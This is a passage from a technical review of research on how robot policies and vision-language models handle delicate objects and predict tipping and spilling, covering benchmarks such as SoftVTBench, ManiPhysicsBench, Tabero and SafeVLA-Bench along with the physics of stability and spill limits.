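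The larger problem is that a cup's strength depends on more than the wall thickness at the point of contact. Judged by thickness alone, a plain cup with an even wall would get nearly the same limit at the lip as halfway down, but Huang and colleagues found that the lip gives way most easily. GraspSense rates the goblet's stem about eight times as strong as the bowl because the glass there is thicker, whereas DefGraspSim found high stress in a wine glass gripped by the stem, where the fingers touch only a small area. The thickness is also partly a guess, because a reconstruction from one photograph has to infer any part of the inner surface that the camera can't see.

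### SoftVTBench: holding on without squashing

*SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates what trained policies do over a whole task, whereas a map or a stress calculation evaluates a planned grasp. A simulated arm picks up a soft pastry or a soft geometric shape and puts it in a basket or on a plate. The simulator tracks points throughout the object and calculates how far they shift relative to one another, as a percentage of the object's size. The policy never receives this number. To pass, it has to deliver the object and keep the peak deformation below a limit set for that object.

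The first version, from July, tested only pi0.5, a VLA. With cameras alone, it delivered the object in 70.4% of trials in the main set of tasks but passed the stricter test in only 21.4%. With simulated touch sensors added to the fingers, it delivered the object in 71.8% and passed the stricter test in 35.6%. The higher pass rate may not be due to touch alone, because the camera-only policy could only open or close its gripper, while the policy with touch could also stop anywhere in between.

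In a fuller version the following month, Jing and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes by running 500 trials of each combination in the main set of tasks.

| Sensors | Gripper control | Delivered | Delivered within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Open or closed | 30.2% | 27.2% |
| Cameras | Continuous | 41.6% | 38.4% |
| Cameras and touch | Open or closed | 41.0% | 28.0% |
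| Cameras and touch | Continuous | 41.4% | 35.0% |

The gain came from finer control of the gripper. When both policies had this control, the one with touch did slightly worse than the one without. A robot that can only open or close its fingers can't adjust its grip for a soft object, even if it has detected that the object is soft.

Touch helped more when the lighting differed from training or when objects were heavier, softer or stiffer. The team also tested two other policies: Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch without language, and FastWAM, which learns to predict video as well as movements. Across the three policies and two sets of tasks, touch increased deliveries in all six comparisons and deliveries within the limit in five. When objects weighed 2.5 times as much as in training, FastWAM delivered 49% with touch and 38% without, and never exceeded the limit. With the other two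 policies, though, touch also tended to increase the number of deliveries that squashed the object. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

FastWAM was the gentlest policy overall. In familiar conditions, between 0.7% and 6.5% of its deliveries exceeded the limit, compared with 10% to 24% for Diffusion Policy. None of the training demonstrations exceeded the limit, so the policies did not copy the excessive squeezing from them.

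Jing and colleagues point out that the limit is not a damage threshold. In July they set it at half of the largest stable deformation. In August they set it from the deformations in a series of stable test grasps, so that about nine in ten of those grasps would pass. Under the July rules, about 70% of the deliveries by the camera-only pi0.5 with the open-or-closed gripper failed the stricter test; under the August rules, about 10% did. The objects and training data also changed, but such a large difference is still a reason to interpret the failure rate cautiously. The simulated pastries are also perfectly elastic, so they always spring back. This test would fail a sponge that the robot squeezed flat, even though the sponge would recover, and would miss a bruise under an apple's skin.

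### What a camera can settle

Sight can identify the kind of object, which is very useful. Beveridge and Nayar measured the mass, stiffness and friction of 270 fruits and vegetables from 52 classes, then used the measurements to simulate robots picking up produce. The table gives the average error in grip force per finger, compared with the smallest force that would hold the item.

| Method | Average error | Successful lifts |
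|---|---|---|
| Same 3 N grip for everything | 2.18 N | 100% |
| Average properties of the class | 0.70 N | 89% |
| Touch, class unknown | 0.61 N | 94% |
| Class and touch together | 0.51 N | 95% |

Knowing that the object is a peach removes about two-thirds of the fixed grip's error. Adding touch removes about a quarter of the remaining error, though the uncertainty ranges of the last three rows overlap. Most of that improvement came from correcting grips that were too weak. The average excess force hardly changed, from 0.22 N with the class alone to 0.21 N with touch added.

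A robot can't infer the condition of an individual object from its class alone. An unripe avocado and a ripe one can look alike but differ greatly in stiffness. Colour is some guide to ripeness in a banana, but much less in an avocado. The robot in this study estimated stiffness as its fingers closed and used the estimates to sort fruit by ripeness as it picked them up.

A package's contents affect how easily it deforms. A sealed can of soda is hard to dent because the gas inside presses outward on the wall, but the can is easy to dent once empty. Water in an open paper cup adds weight but does not support the upper wall in this way.

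A camera can detect some wear, such as creases in a carton, but not paper softened by an hour of holding coffee, or the flaws that made one of Abramian and colleagues' cans almost 50% stronger than another. Better instruments can find some of these flaws. Cuccia, Serlin and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Localized Failure Mechanism for Real Cylindrical Shells*, scanned cans with a precise distance sensor and found that, at loads as low as 60% of the collapse load, a dimple starts to grow where the wall will eventually buckle. By poking three unmodified cans at that spot, they predicted each can's collapse load to within 1%.

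No such test exists yet for fruit. The robot can measure the stiffness of a peach during a grasp, but it also needs to know how much pressure a peach of that stiffness can take before it bruises. Beveridge and Nayar measured mass, shape, stiffness and friction, but not the force at which each fruit is damaged.

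## Whether trained robot policies grip delicate objects more gently

A model can correctly identify an egg as fragile and still close the robot's gripper on it at full force. Questions about objects can test whether a model identifies the fragile ones, but to test whether a policy grips them gently, researchers need to know how hard it grips each object and how much force the object can take.

Two widely used simulated test suites, SimplerEnv and LIBERO, cannot detect damage because they treat every object as perfectly rigid. A policy that delivers an egg gets the same score whether its grip was gentle or would have crushed a real egg. Park and colleagues built ManiPhysicsBench to add a damage check to both suites. It counts all completed tasks and safely completed tasks separately. OopsieVerse and SafeVLA-Bench also do this, and SafeVLA-Bench applies safety rules to the robot and its surroundings.

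### How ManiPhysicsBench judges a grasp

The benchmark draws on ManiPhysicsZoo, a library of 91 objects (50 household, 33 industrial and 8 laboratory items). Each entry gives the object's shape, mass and material properties, with published sources for those properties. The team included an object only if squeezing could spoil it for its intended use, which ruled out towels. The object's appearance also had to give some clue to how firmly a robot should hold it, so that a policy that uses camera images has a fair chance.

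The assessment has four steps:

1. A policy steers a simulated arm that picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. The simulator records where the two jaws touch the object, the direction in which they press, and how hard. Any contact by both jaws that lasts at least 0.2 seconds counts as a grasp.
2. After the trial, a physics program rebuilds each grasp with a deformable model of the object between two silicone pads.
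3. The program squeezes the model harder and harder until it meets a damage criterion. The force at that point is the damage threshold for that grasp. If the calculation fails, the team uses the median threshold of the five nearest grasps on the same object.
4. If the recorded force is above the threshold, the grasp counts as damaging. One damaging grasp is enough to make the trial unsafe.

Brittle objects count as damaged when the stress anywhere in them reaches the material's strength. Strawberries and boiled potatoes count as damaged when at least 1% of their volume has deformed permanently, and thin-walled containers when any part of the wall has. For each kind of damage there is an easy, a medium and a difficult object, and more difficult objects have a narrower range of safe forces. The team included only tasks that a scripted robot had completed without damage, so every task has a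 safe solution.

These calculations are too slow to guide a robot while it works. A typical strawberry grasp takes about nine minutes to assess, and one paper-cup grasp took about 50 minutes.

### Most deliveries damaged the object

Park and colleagues tested ten published policies on SimplerEnv, which simulates a WidowX arm, and twelve on LIBERO, which simulates a Panda arm. Each policy had 12 trials with each object. The table gives averages across policies for the hard and medium objects.

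| Object | Difficulty | SimplerEnv, completed | SimplerEnv, safely | LIBERO, completed | LIBERO, safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | Hard | 45.0% | 0.8% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| Cherry tomato | Medium | 73.3% | 65.0% | 13.2% | 4.2% |
| Boiled potato | Hard | 60.0% | 0.8% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Strawberry | Medium | 55.0% | 9.2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Paper cup | Hard | 33.3% | 3.3% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Portion cup | Medium | 23.3% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 5.6% |
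| Average | | 48.3% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 1.9% |

Of the ten policies on SimplerEnv, only pi0 delivered the egg safely, and it did so once. CogACT delivered the egg in 11 of 12 trials but damaged it every time.

The cherry tomato accounts for about four-fifths of the average safe success rate on SimplerEnv. Without it, the policies completed 43% of the tasks but had a safe success rate of only 3%. The tomato may have escaped damage because it is small, not because the policies gripped it gently. The model egg is about 45 mm wide and the tomato 30 mm, so the egg stops each finger about 7 mm earlier. Each finger presses with roughly 1 N more force for every millimetre it stops short of fully closed. The same command to close fully therefore puts about 7 N more force on the egg, which also has the lower damage threshold.

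The safe success rate on LIBERO is low mostly because policies could not do the tasks at all, and five of the twelve never completed one. Of the tasks that were completed, 15% were done without damage, compared with 28% on SimplerEnv. The portion cup was an exception, as pi0 delivered it seven times and damaged it only once. This was partly because of where pi0 happened to grip the cup, whose damage threshold varies greatly with the point of contact.

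### How much depends on the assumptions

This benchmark counts an egg as damaged when a crack starts on the inside of the shell, under the pad, which happens at a median force of 5.05 N. In the published compression tests that Park and colleagues reproduced, such a crack stopped growing, and the half-eggshells broke only at about 35 to 50 N. The policies' peak force on a delivered egg was typically about twice the threshold on SimplerEnv, or roughly 10 N, and nearly four times the threshold on LIBERO, close to the simulated gripper's limit of 20 N. Many real eggs might therefore arrive in one piece with a hairline crack. The team counts this as damage because US grading rules exclude cracked eggs from the grades for intact ones, even if nothing leaks. That standard suits a robot packing eggs for sale but is stricter than necessary for one making an omelette.

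The results are clearer for the paper cups. The typical peak force was six times the threshold on both platforms, or roughly 11 N per finger for the smaller cup.

The results also depend on the assumed gripper controller, which sets how much force a given closing command produces. Halving all the recorded forces raised the safe success rate on SimplerEnv from 13.5% to 24.9%, while doubling them, within the gripper's limits, lowered it to 3.6%. These changes also show the effect of all the thresholds being wrong by a factor of two, but they don't cover the much larger gap between the force that causes a hairline crack in an egg and the force that breaks it. At all three force levels, every grasp the team analysed had some closing position that would have held the object safely, but the policies still closed the gripper almost fully.

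How gently a policy can grip depends partly on the gripper's minimum force. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (Kang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the force ranges of six commercial grippers. The Franka Hand, the usual gripper for a Panda arm, starts at 30 N, and the popular Robotiq 2F-85 starts at 20 N. A policy that chose the right force for a paper cup could not apply it with either of them. Kang and colleagues built a gripper for about $150 that goes down to 0.45 N.

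ManiPhysicsBench covers only damage from squeezing, so an egg that the robot drops or knocks against the table does not count as damaged. The object also keeps its shape during the trial, so a cup never buckles and slips out of the fingers. Park and colleagues have not yet checked the damage predictions on physical robots.

### Training labels that record only open or closed

The evaluation software for these suites normally rounds gripper commands to open or closed. Park and colleagues turned the rounding off. The policies could then stop the fingers partway, but they rarely did. Their commands clustered near fully open and fully closed, in much the same pattern for the egg, the tomato and the walnut.

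The proposed cause is the way training data is labelled. Many developers reduce the gripper's position in each recorded demonstration to "open" or "closed", so a light grip on an egg gets the same label as a firm grip on a wrench. A policy trained on these labels learns when to close the gripper but not how far. Even if it recognises the egg, it has no example of a gentler command to imitate.

In *Tabero*, a simulated benchmark for gentle handling, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that asking a policy to be gentle barely reduced its grip force. They trained the policy on demonstrations of firm and gentle grasps, with instructions such as "firmly" or "gently", but kept only open-or-closed labels for the gripper. The policy's average grip force, summed over both fingers, was 35.8 N when told to be firm and 34.6 N when told to be gentle. This follows almost directly from the design,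 because the demonstrators' gripper was set to close with less force for gentle grasps, while the test gripper always ran at full strength and the policy had no command to change that. In SoftVTBench, too, letting the gripper stop partway accounted for the improvement that had first seemed to come from touch sensors.

### Retraining a policy with object-specific labels

Park and colleagues then tried better labels. They used the language model GPT-5.6-Luna to search the written instructions in Bridge, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, for objects that a full-force grip could damage. This selected 8,836 of the 53,192 demonstrations. In these, they replaced the "closed" label with a closing position calculated to produce a suitable force for that kind of object. Where they had no estimate of the force that would damage an object, they used the force needed to lift a typical example,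 plus a margin. They left the arm movements and all other labels unchanged.

They trained a version of QwenGR00T, the policy that had completed the most tasks on SimplerEnv, with the new labels. Across the hard and medium objects, its safe success rate was 25.0%, compared with 13.9% for the published version, but its overall success rate was only 38.9%, down from 70.8%. Converted into trials, the results look like this:

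| Object (12 trials each) | Published, completed | Published, safely | Relabelled, completed | Relabelled, safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cherry tomato | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Boiled potato | 11 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Strawberry | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paper cup | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Portion cup | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 10 | 28 | 18 |

Seven of the eight additional safe deliveries were boiled potatoes. The relabelled policy delivered the egg only once, and damaged it. It also damaged every paper cup and portion cup it delivered. Park and colleagues trace the cup damage to the Bridge instructions, which usually refer only to a "cup". The new labels therefore did not teach the policy to treat a paper cup differently from a sturdier one.

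A policy that gripped everything more weakly would also damage fewer objects, but it would drop more of them. To check for this, the team had both versions pick up a slippery ice cube, which needs a firm grip. The published version succeeded in 6 of 12 trials and the relabelled one in 7, and both closed the gripper almost completely (96% and 94% on average). The relabelled policy therefore had not weakened its grip on every object. Among the brittle and soft objects, it also tended to close the gripper less on the harder ones.

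The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the labels. The published policy was trained on Bridge and a second dataset, while the relabelled one was trained only on Bridge, using a method that adjusts a small share of the language component's weights. Either difference could account for some of the lost deliveries. A fairer comparison would be with a policy trained the same way as the relabelled one, but on the original labels.

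### Policies that command a force

Finger position is an awkward way to specify a gentle grip, because the right position depends on the object's size and softness. Kang and colleagues give the example of a cherry tomato that has softened for two days, which looks almost the same but requires the fingers to close to a different width. Potato chips of slightly different sizes also need different widths, although the force that holds them is similar. Several groups therefore train policies to output a target force as well as a position. A simple controller reads force sensors in the fingertips and opens or closes the fingers until the measured force matches the target.

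Wu and colleagues built such a policy for Tabero. They replayed existing demonstrations in a simulator with touch sensors, at full gripper strength for "firmly" and at 25% or 10% for "gently". With the 25% setting, the trained policy averaged 31.3 N and succeeded in 87% of trials when told to be firm, and averaged 8.5 N and succeeded in 79% when told to be gentle. With the 10% setting, the average gentle force fell to 3.7 N, but the policy succeeded in only 52% of gentle trials. Wu and colleagues did not measure damage, and peak forces were higher than these averages. At the 25% setting, the peak force under gentle instructions was about 20 N, or 10 N per finger, enough to crack Park and colleagues' simulated egg.

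They also trained versions with parts missing, using the 10% setting:

| What the policy had | Success, firm | Success, gentle | Average force when gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch readings, no force targets in training | 40% | 1% | 2.0 N |
| Force targets in training, no touch readings | 82% | 45% | 3.1 N |
| Both | 86% | 52% | 3.7 N |

In the middle row, a policy that received only images and the instruction set nearly the same gentle force as the full version and succeeded almost as often. It still relied on touch indirectly, since the controller used the fingertip sensors to reach that force. This result suggests a narrower conclusion than the one on Wu and colleagues' conference poster, which says that vision alone cannot regulate contact forces.

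Tabero also leaves open whether a policy can recognize which objects need care, because a person has to see the egg and add "gently" to the instruction. The exact word matters. With "lightly", which had not appeared in training, the average force was 14.5 N, four times the force for "gently" and not far below the 18.1 N for "forcefully". *VTLA-RL* (2026) builds on this work with a policy that learns by trial and error to adapt its grip to different loads, without force adverbs. In its tests of the adverb-based approach, the firm command did not always work better than the gentle one, which used about half the force.

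In *Tactile-VLA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested on a real robot whether a policy can infer the right force from the object. They added touch readings and a force output to pi0. For the demonstrations, people used a handheld gripper with touch sensors, so they could feel how hard they were squeezing. The researchers trained the policy on six objects, then had it try to lift those and six new ones, with ten trials each. A lift counted only if it worked on the first attempt without visibly deforming the object.

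Tactile-VLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with two fragile objects it had not seen before, a blueberry and a paper box, while pi0 succeeded in none. It also lifted an unfamiliar nail every time, while pi0 did so in three of ten trials, so Tactile-VLA was not simply gentler with everything. Its measured forces were highest for heavy objects and lowest for fragile ones, including the new ones. This is the most direct evidence that a VLA can use general knowledge about objects to choose a suitable grip. The evidence is still limited, because the test included only two unfamiliar fragile objects and would miss a bruise under the blueberry's skin. Also, pi0 had neither touch sensing nor training on forces, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

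Policies can also fail when they are given the right force. *VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives the policy the desired force along with a picture of the goal. Grip force rose consistently with the requested force, but the robot hand lifted an egg in only 70% of trials and a toothpaste tube in 80%.

### Prediction and correction

Touch sensors help some tasks far more than others. In *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared pi0.5, which uses only cameras, with TaF-VLA, a version that also receives touch. They first trained its touch module on more than 10 million touch images paired with measured forces, so that it would register how hard the contact was as well as what it looked like. Over seven real-world tasks with 15 trials each, TaF-VLA succeeded in 64.8% of trials and pi0.5 in 37.1%.

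In the delicate task in this set, moving a piece of chocolate without breaking or marking it, TaF-VLA succeeded in 14 of 15 trials and the camera-only pi0.5 in 11. This was one of the smaller gaps in the set and could be due to chance. The researchers describe the camera-only policy as comparable when an object is light and needs only a gentle grip. When they fitted touch sensors that had not been used to train the module, success on the chocolate fell to 73.3%, the same as with cameras alone. Touch mattered much more when the robot had to pick up weights with tweezers, which pi0.5 never managed. A camera can't show the tweezers starting to slip before the weight drops.

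A policy can learn a suitable grip for a light, familiar object from demonstrations and repeat it, but it has to adjust its grip on a heavy or slippery object as the load changes. In both Tabero and Tactile-VLA, the policy still predicts a target force, and the robot uses touch to correct its grip to reach that force.

The correction also has to be fast. Kang and colleagues estimate that a robot has to respond to slip within about 50 ms, while a large policy takes 100 to 1,000 ms to produce its next command. They therefore use a slow policy to move the arm and decide when to close the gripper, and a small, fast one to set the force more than 30 times a second from touch and a wrist camera. On six real tasks with delicate objects such as tofu and cherry tomatoes, this worked better than using one policy for everything. In *FORTH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that tightens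 only when it detects a slip starting. On a thin shell that deforms permanently, its peak force was 29 times lower than that of a controller that simply increased its grip and crushed the shell. They argue that researchers should publish grip force alongside success rate, since a policy can succeed more often without handling objects any better.

Robots without touch sensors can get some of this information from the gripper's motor. In *MIM-VLA*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2026) had a robot squeeze two objects in turn, then choose the one that resisted more. A policy that received the motor's current, position and speed chose correctly in 75.0% of trials. The same kind of policy without these signals chose correctly in 48.8%, which is no better than guessing. The method can distinguish a real object from a replica that looks the same, but only after squeezing both.

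Tactile-VLA can also adjust its force after a failed attempt. A version that reasons in words about its touch readings wiped a blackboard with 3.5 N, detected that the chalk was still there and tried again with 6.7 N. It succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 15% without the reasoning. Unlike a blackboard, many delicate objects cannot withstand a wrong first attempt. In Han's experiments, raw tofu needed 0.5 N to hold, not far below the controller's cap of 1.7 N. Touch feedback can adjust a grip within that range, but it cannot help if the policy's first squeeze is 10 N.

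## Stability: predicting what will tip or spill

An object has to stand by itself once the robot's fingers let go. Its stability depends on the object itself, the surface that supports it and whatever disturbs it, so a bottle that stands on a sloping shelf may still fall when a finger brushes it.

### How far an object can lean

A resting object tips once its centre of mass, the point where its weight effectively acts, is no longer above its support area. This is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points where the object touches the surface.

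Suppose that a round bottle has a base of radius b and that its centre of mass is on its axis, at height h. If the shelf tilts by an angle θ, the point below the centre of mass moves a distance h tan θ towards the lower edge of the base. The bottle tips when that distance reaches b:

tan(tipping angle) = b / h

If the bottle has a radius of 3.5 cm and a centre of mass 10 cm above its base, the tangent of the tipping angle is 0.35, so it tips at about 19 degrees. For a box, b is half the width in the direction of the tilt. A cereal box 30 cm tall, 20 cm wide and 6 cm deep tips forwards at 11 degrees but doesn't tip sideways until 34 degrees.

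The support area can be smaller than the outline. Many soda bottles stand on five small feet. If the feet touch the shelf 3.5 cm from the centre, the nearest edge of the support area between them is only 2.8 cm from the centre, and the tipping angle in that direction falls to 16 degrees. A side-view camera may not show the feet clearly.

### When a push tips an object and when it slides

A finger that pushes sideways with force P at height y tends to turn the bottle about the far edge of its base. The turning effect is Py, and the bottle's weight resists with mgb. Tipping starts when P exceeds mgb/y, while sliding starts when P exceeds μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient between bottle and shelf. The lower threshold is reached first, so the bottle tips rather than slides if the push lands higher than b/μ. With a coefficient of 0.4, that height is 8.75 cm. On a slippery shelf with a coefficient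 of 0.2, it is 17.5 cm, and most pushes slide the bottle.

The table shows the results of both tests for the half-litre drink bottle, modelled as a straight cylinder 20 cm tall that weighs 25 g empty. The angles include the effect of water running to the low side.

| Contents | Height of centre of mass | Tipping angle | Push at 15 cm that starts it tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10.0 cm | 19° | 0.06 N |
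| 150 ml of water | 3.1 cm | 41° | 0.40 N |
| 500 ml of water | 6.7 cm | 27° | 1.2 N |

No single stability score could rank the three bottles correctly for both situations, because the one holding 150 ml is the steadiest on a sloping shelf and the full one is the steadiest next to a retreating gripper. The forces in the last column are only enough to start a bottle tipping. A bottle that a finger touches briefly will usually rock back, but it will fall if the finger keeps pushing until the centre of mass has passed the edge.

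An accelerating tray disturbs the bottle much like a push at the height of its centre of mass. The empty bottle tips if the tray accelerates at more than g × b/h, or 3.4 m/s², unless the bottle slides first.

### Spilling is a separate failure

A capped bottle can fall over without losing a drop, and an open mug can spill while it stands squarely on its base. The surface of a liquid stays level when the vessel tilts slowly. In a cylinder of radius r, the liquid therefore climbs r tan θ up the low side, and it reaches the rim when this equals the gap d between the resting surface and the rim:

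tan(spill angle) = d / r

Sideways acceleration has a similar effect. Under a steady acceleration a, the surface settles at an angle whose tangent is a/g, so a level vessel spills at

a = g × d / r

A mug with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the rim, spills when it is tilted 14 degrees or accelerated horizontally at 2.5 m/s². If its centre of mass is 4.5 cm above its base, it would tip over at about 40 degrees.

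These limits leave out sloshing. When an arm starts abruptly, the liquid overshoots its steady angle. Without damping, the surface would swing to roughly twice that angle, which would cut the mug's limit to about 1.2 m/s². Liquid in a mug this size rocks back and forth three to four times a second, so small jerks at that rate can build up into a spill even if none would cause one alone.

An arm should hold a mug level when moving slowly, but it can move faster without spilling if it leans the mug into the acceleration, which keeps the liquid's surface parallel to the rim.

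### Judging a tower from a picture

Most research on judging stability by eye uses towers of blocks. Battaglia and colleagues argued in 2013 that people predict what such a tower will do by running a rough physical simulation in their heads. In 2016, Lerer and colleagues trained neural networks to predict which towers would fall. Later researchers have reused the group's photographs of real wooden towers as a test.

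A tower stands if, at every level, the combined centre of mass of everything above lies over the block below. Checking each pair of neighbouring blocks separately is not enough. Suppose three equal cubes are stacked, each shifted 40% of a width beyond the one below. Each upper cube would balance alone on its neighbour, because its centre is less than half a width from the middle of the cube below. But the combined centre of the top two is 60% of a width from the middle of the bottom cube, so they fall. With shifts of 30%, that distance is 45% and the tower stands.

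People are only moderately good at judging whether a tower is stable. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) tested people and five VLMs on 100 of the photographs of wooden towers with two to four blocks. People judged 65.6% of them correctly. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance, Claude 3's small lead over chance could have been luck, and the other three models showed no sign of being able to judge stability. GPT-4V and Claude 3 were much better at listing the blocks' colours from top to bottom, so they could at least identify what was in the picture.

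VLMs can learn to predict stability, at least in the kind of scene they are trained on. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of towers with two to seven blocks, about half of them stable at each height. People were right 63% of the time overall, ranging from 71% for three blocks to 56% for seven. Small versions of the open model Qwen2-VL started near chance. After training on 10,000 pictures of towers with two to four blocks, they reached 68% to 83% on new towers of those heights, mostly better than people.

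However, the larger trained model beat chance on the photographs of real towers only when there were four blocks. A model trained on people's answers instead of the correct ones did better on the photographs, even though people's answers were right only 63.5% of the time. This may be because people's mistakes depend less on the details of computer-generated images.

The researchers also showed models pyramids of blocks and asked whether anything would fall if a red block were removed. A robot must make the same prediction when it pulls a dish out of a stack. Models trained only on towers failed at this task, and models trained only on pyramids could not judge towers. A model trained on both did well on both, so the earlier failures came from the training data rather than a lack of capacity.

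### From judging a tower to building one

Placing an object requires a model to choose a position as well as judge one. In a follow-up, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, on towers of two to four simulated cubes. They trained separate copies on four tasks:

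- say whether a tower with an off-centre top block is stable;
- say how far to move that top block sideways to make the tower more stable;
- say how far to move a block lying beside the tower so that it lines up with it;
- say how far to move that block both sideways and up so that it rests on top.

One set of copies learned by trial and error, earning the highest reward when the tower was stable and the moved block was exactly centred. The other set learned from examples of correct answers. The team expected trial and error to teach more general physics, as playing with blocks seems to do for children.

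Both methods worked on the task they had practised. The copies trained to judge stability were right 94% and 97% of the time. In the sideways tasks, both methods scored almost exactly the maximum of 20 points. When the task was to put a block on top, trial and error scored 17.3 and learning from examples scored 19.9.

Little of this carried over to related tasks. A copy that could centre a top block perfectly scored about zero when the block lay on the floor, although only the distances were larger. The same copies had learned exactly how far off centre a top block was, which is all that the stability question requires, but they judged stability correctly only 62% to 79% of the time, depending on the training method. The copies trained to judge stability got about 60% right on the 100 photographs of real towers. This was five or six points below the human average, a gap that could be chance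 with so few photographs.

The team also found that a simple classifier could read a tower's stability from the model's internal activity even before training. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have used a visual shortcut, since a few pixels along the centre line of these images show whether the top block is too far over to balance. This is a simpler explanation than the model encoding stability but failing to use it.

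The largest model in these training experiments has 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models. They do show that a high score on one stability task does not reliably predict a high score on another, even when both depend on the same distance. Robots face much larger changes between tasks than a block that starts on the floor. Towers are also an easy case for judging stability from camera images, because the blocks have simple shapes and no contents.

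### SafeVLA-Bench: safety rules for whole movements

A robot can also tip or spill things on the way to a successful placement. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recorded policies carrying out existing simulated tasks, then checked each recording against up to eight safety rules. It tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, an expanded version of the RoboCasa kitchen simulator. The table gives the share of episodes that broke each rule, counting only episodes where the rule applied.

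| Rule | Limit | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm or gripper pressing on furniture | 200 N | not scored | 35.6% |
| Held object pressing on furniture | 200 N | not scored | 1.0% |
| Any contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Movement of a neighbouring object | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tilt of the held object while carried | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Held object slipping down in the grip | 2 cm | 0% | not scored |
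| Torque in the arm's joints | 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
| Arm touching itself | any contact | 1.9% | 3.6% |

An episode counts as safe only if it breaks none of the rules that apply. The 15 LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their episodes. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful episodes were unsafe. The most successful policy on RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its tasks, but 50.1% of its episodes were safe, which ranked it sixth of nine for safety.

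Some violations are not due to a flaw in the policy. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the task or the rule may need changing.

Objects could still break in a manipulation counted as "safe" here. The 200 N limit comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, and it is about 40 times the force that cracks Park and colleagues' simulated egg. None of the eight rules checks whether an object stays upright after the robot lets go of it, though the 5 mm rule does detect neighbours that the robot knocks over or nudges.

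Policies broke the tilt rule more often than any other rule where it applied, which was in an eighth of the LIBERO episodes and a third of those on RoboCasa-365. A policy's success rate did not indicate how often it broke the rule. MolmoAct2 had the highest average success rate on LIBERO, 97.9%, but also tilted objects too far most often, in 28% of the episodes where the rule applied. VLA-Adapter succeeded almost as often and broke the rule in 7% of such episodes.

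### Does a 15-degree limit prevent spills?

The simulators contain no liquid in these tests, so the tilt limit is a proxy for spilling. Fan and colleagues call this proxy conservative and say that detecting real spills would need further signals. The formulas above, which treat each vessel as a straight-sided cylinder, show when the proxy works.

| Vessel | Gap below the rim | Spills at | Steady acceleration that spills it |
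|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, radius 4 cm | 3 cm | 37° | 7.4 m/s² |
| Mug, radius 4 cm | 1 cm | 14° | 2.5 m/s² |
| Mug, radius 4 cm | 0.5 cm | 7° | 1.2 m/s² |
| Soup bowl, radius 8 cm | 1 cm | 7° | 1.2 m/s² |

The mug filled to 1 cm below the rim starts to spill just before it reaches the 15-degree limit, but slowly tilting it to 15 degrees spills less than 4 ml, under a teaspoon. The same tilt would pour about 230 ml out of the soup bowl, even though the rule allows it. For the emptier mug, the rule is too strict, because it forbids a 20-degree tilt that spills nothing.

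The larger omission is acceleration, since a robot that keeps the mug level but accelerates it at 3 m/s² will spill it without breaking the tilt rule. Tilt and acceleration also combine, so a 10-degree tilt with an acceleration of 1 m/s² in the wrong direction is enough to cause a spill. The benchmark does record whether the robot's hand accelerates at more than 5 m/s², but this does not affect the safety score, and the threshold is twice the acceleration at which a level mug spills.

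The rule measures how far the object has turned from its starting orientation, but only while the gripper holds it more than 5 cm above its starting height, so a spill below that height does not count. The benchmark switches the rule off for objects that cannot spill, such as empty bowls and sealed cartons, and for sliding a wine bottle into a rack, which requires a tilt of about 60 degrees. The rule stays on in a RoboCasa-365 task that moves an item from the counter to the stove, so some of the objects that tilted too far may have had nothing in them to spill.

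Raising the tilt limit to 30 degrees makes little difference to the overall results. The average share of safe episodes rises from 78.1% to 79.1% on LIBERO and from 49.1% to 53.0% on RoboCasa-365. In the median RoboCasa-365 episode with excessive tilt, the object stayed past 15 degrees for nearly three seconds, long enough for a liquid to pour. Excessive contact forces, by comparison, typically lasted a fifth of a second or less.

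Fan and colleagues also used the rules to train a policy. They collected 607 pairs of successful attempts by pi0.5, each with a safe and an unsafe attempt from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Its share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. All the tasks in this experiment involved empty bowls, where the tilt rule is switched off, so the result is not evidence that the training would reduce spills.

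### StressDream: searching for the spill in advance

A fixed limit can't account for what is in a particular vessel. A video world model might, because it learns from recordings what tends to happen. It generates a video of the likely result from the current camera images and a planned movement. But a spill that happens once in ten attempts will be missing from most of the videos, so a robot that checks only one or two will usually underestimate the risk.

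Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the bad outcome deliberately. Their model generates each video from a block of random numbers, and for a given movement those numbers fully determine what happens in it. The method has four steps:

1. The model generates a video of the planned movement.
2. A VLM watches the video and answers a question such as whether the coffee beans have spilled. The score is the difference between the logarithms of its probabilities for "yes" and "no".
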